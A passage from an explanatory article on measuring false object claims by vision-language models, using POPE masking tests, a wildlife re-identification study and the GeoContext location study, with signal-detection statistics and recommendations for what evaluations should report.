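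Blacking out 75% of the picture itself had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from between 94% and 98% to between 76% and 81%. Guessing scores 50%, so the models lost between a third and two fifths of their advantage over guessing (calculated), though Lan and colleagues consider this a small loss for such severe damage. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and covering the image doesn't change the right answer to those. A model that correctly stopped reporting many of the present objects once they were hidden would therefore still keep much of its score.

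Their tests on individual objects are more informative. For questions about an object that was in the image, they covered it with a black shape or a black rectangle, or used an image model to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often, on POPE, each model still said the original object was there.

| Model | Original picture | Object's shape blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
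| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The two middle columns aren't clear false-alarm rates, because a mask can still suggest the object it covers. A black patch in the shape of a dog is good evidence of a dog, and a person might reasonably assume that a rectangle over a baseball player's hand hides a glove. Replacing the object is a fairer test for false alarms, although an imperfect edit could leave traces of the original.

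InternVL3-8B's POPE accuracy was 98%, so its false-alarm rate on the ordinary questions can't have been more than about 5% (calculated). After the object was replaced, the false-alarm rate was 37%. The edited pictures keep everything that usually surrounds the object, which makes them harder than POPE's ordinary questions about absent objects. POPE accuracy is still somewhat useful for comparing these models, since those with higher accuracy tended to make fewer false claims after replacement (a calculated rank correlation of about 0.5 for six models). But it doesn't show how often a model will make false claims when the rest of the scene strongly suggests the object.

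### Two reports that separate sensitivity from bias

Two studies from 2026 report enough detail to show where a model's errors come from. Rayeed and colleagues tested 18 open models on whether two wildlife photographs show the same individual animal. A wrong "same" answer corresponds to a false object claim because it reports a match that doesn't exist.

The researchers made three sets of photo pairs with the help of DINOv2, a model that measures how similar two images look. In the easy set, photos of the same animal look alike and photos of different animals don't. In the hard set, photos of the same animal look different and photos of different animals look alike. For the random set, the researchers ignored appearance when choosing pairs. Each set has 5,000 pairs from five species, and half of the pairs show the same animal.

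The paper gives d′ and c for each set, and rearranging their definitions gives back the two rates:

$$z(H) = \tfrac{1}{2}d' - c, \qquad z(F) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d' - c$$

Here are the results for two models. The rates are approximate because the published values combine five species.

| | Easy | Random | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B: same animal recognized (calculated) | 98% | 95% | 87% |
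| Qwen2.5-VL-3B: different animals called the same (calculated) | 40% | 84% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B: same animal recognized (calculated) | 70% | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B: different animals called the same (calculated) | 22% | 34% | 57% |

On random pairs, Qwen3-VL-30B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-3B (60.2% against 55.9%), but Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the higher d′ (0.66 against 0.52). Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost accuracy because it answered "same" to nearly everything. Its false-alarm rate also ranged from 40% to 97% depending on the pairs, so a single false-alarm rate would be hard to interpret without a description of the absent targets.

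In the hard set, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d′, meaning they answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one. They seem to have relied on resemblance, which the researchers had deliberately made misleading. MegaDescriptor, a specialist program for recognizing individual animals, also failed this way, so the hard set is better for showing what a model relies on than for predicting its error rate in ordinary use.

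*GeoContext* tests whether a model can tell if a street photo was taken within 150 meters of a named place, a decision that a delivery company might automate. The false claims name places from just over 150 meters to 6 kilometers away. Where possible, the false place is about as commonly used for giving directions as the true one, so that a model can't reject it merely for being the wrong sort of place.

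The study tested five models, including some from 2026:

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, 150–300 m away (calculated) | False claims accepted, 3–6 km away (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 79% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 61% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 35% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 26% | 10% |

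For the nearest places, the models that accepted more true claims also accepted more false ones, in the same order. This mostly reflects differences in their threshold for accepting a claim, since no model had a d′ (a measure of how well it separates true claims from false ones) above 0.68 at that distance. For the farthest places, Gemini accepted more true claims and fewer false ones than either Haiku or Qwen3-VL-235B.

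The published percentages imply about 108 true claims and 941 false ones for most models (calculated). With that mix, a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. Claude Opus 5 would be right 83% of the time and Gemini 68%, although Gemini had the higher d′ at every distance. With equal numbers of true and false claims, Gemini would be right 79% of the time and Claude Opus 5 67%. Accuracy therefore means little here without the share of false claims.

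Which model suits the delivery company depends on whether rejecting honest drivers or accepting false claims would hurt it more. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 drivers' claims are true and the false ones have the same spread of distances as in the study. Gemini would reject about 62 honest drivers and accept 18 false claims, while Opus would reject about 502 honest drivers and accept 7 false claims (all calculated).

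Confidence scores help identify errors from some models but not others. Gemini gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 97.6% of the false claims it accepted, compared with 9.8% for Opus. If a company had a person review every claim accepted with confidence below 0.8, it could catch most of the false claims Opus accepted but almost none of Gemini's.

The study also checked in two ways whether the models used the photo. All five models rejected every claim when the photo was plain gray. When the photo came from another continent, four models accepted at most 3.5% of the claims, but Haiku accepted 18.1%.

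### Whether locating things predicted these results

Both studies also tested the same models on locating things, which allows a more direct check of what a location score predicts.

In *GeoContext*, the models had to say where a photo was taken, given a true but imprecise hint. Across the five models, the share of answers within a kilometer has a rank correlation of +0.8 with d′ for the farthest false claims and −0.7 with the overall false-alarm rate (both calculated). Models that located photos more accurately thus tended to have fewer false alarms. But the two most accurate, Opus and Gemini, had similar location scores (52.6% and 51.2%) and very different overall false-alarm rates (13.1% and 35.1%).

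The link was weaker for animals. Rayeed and colleagues scored how well each of 18 models drew a box around an animal, and this score has a rank correlation of only about +0.1 with d′ on random pairs. Leaving out two models that mostly copied the example box from the prompt raises the correlation to +0.3, which could still be chance (both calculated). LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna had the fifth-best boxes but said "same" for every pair. A weak link isn't surprising, because finding an animal and recognizing an individual are different skills, but a user who relied on the box score would have been misled.

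### What to report

The two studies between them cover most of what a user would need:

| What to report | *GeoContext* | Rayeed and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | both | approximate rates follow from d′ and c |
| Near and far absent targets | five ranges of distance | easy, random and hard pairs |
| Share of absent trials | about 90% (calculated) | 50% |
| A way to answer "not there" | "no" | "no" |
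| Wrong rejections | 6.5% to 55.6% | approximate rates follow from d′ and c |
| 95% intervals | not given with the rates | given for accuracy |

When the target is present, a retrieval or grounding test should also distinguish whether the model gives the right location, gives a wrong one or wrongly rejects the request. The hit rate combines the first two outcomes, so Claude 3 Opus could have a hit rate of 67% on MMNeedle while finding 5% of the photos.

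Requests for a location should also include a "not there" option. Both studies use yes/no questions, but a model can answer such questions well and still draw boxes around absent objects, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on POPE and FineCops-Ref. The answer format can greatly change behavior. In *GeoContext*'s location task, 43.6% of responses named no building when the format allowed that, compared with 1.6% when it required a name.

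Models may not use an "unknown" option even when it is offered. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to yes/no questions and removed the image, six of their seven models never chose it, and the seventh, InternVL3-8B, chose it 11% of the time. Researchers should therefore report how often each model used the option and how they scored replies in the wrong format. Rayeed and colleagues set up their scoring program so that "I am not sure" would not count as a "no".

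Confidence intervals matter most when there are few trials of one kind. Opus's 47.2% acceptance rate for true claims appears to come from 17 of 36 trials, which gives a 95% interval of 32% to 63% (calculated). The uncertainty is probably larger, because photos from the same site resemble each other. For rare targets, the number of absent trials is the main limit. Even if a model makes no false claims, it takes about 300 independent absent trials to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. If only one request in 100 has a target, a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about one false location for every correct one.
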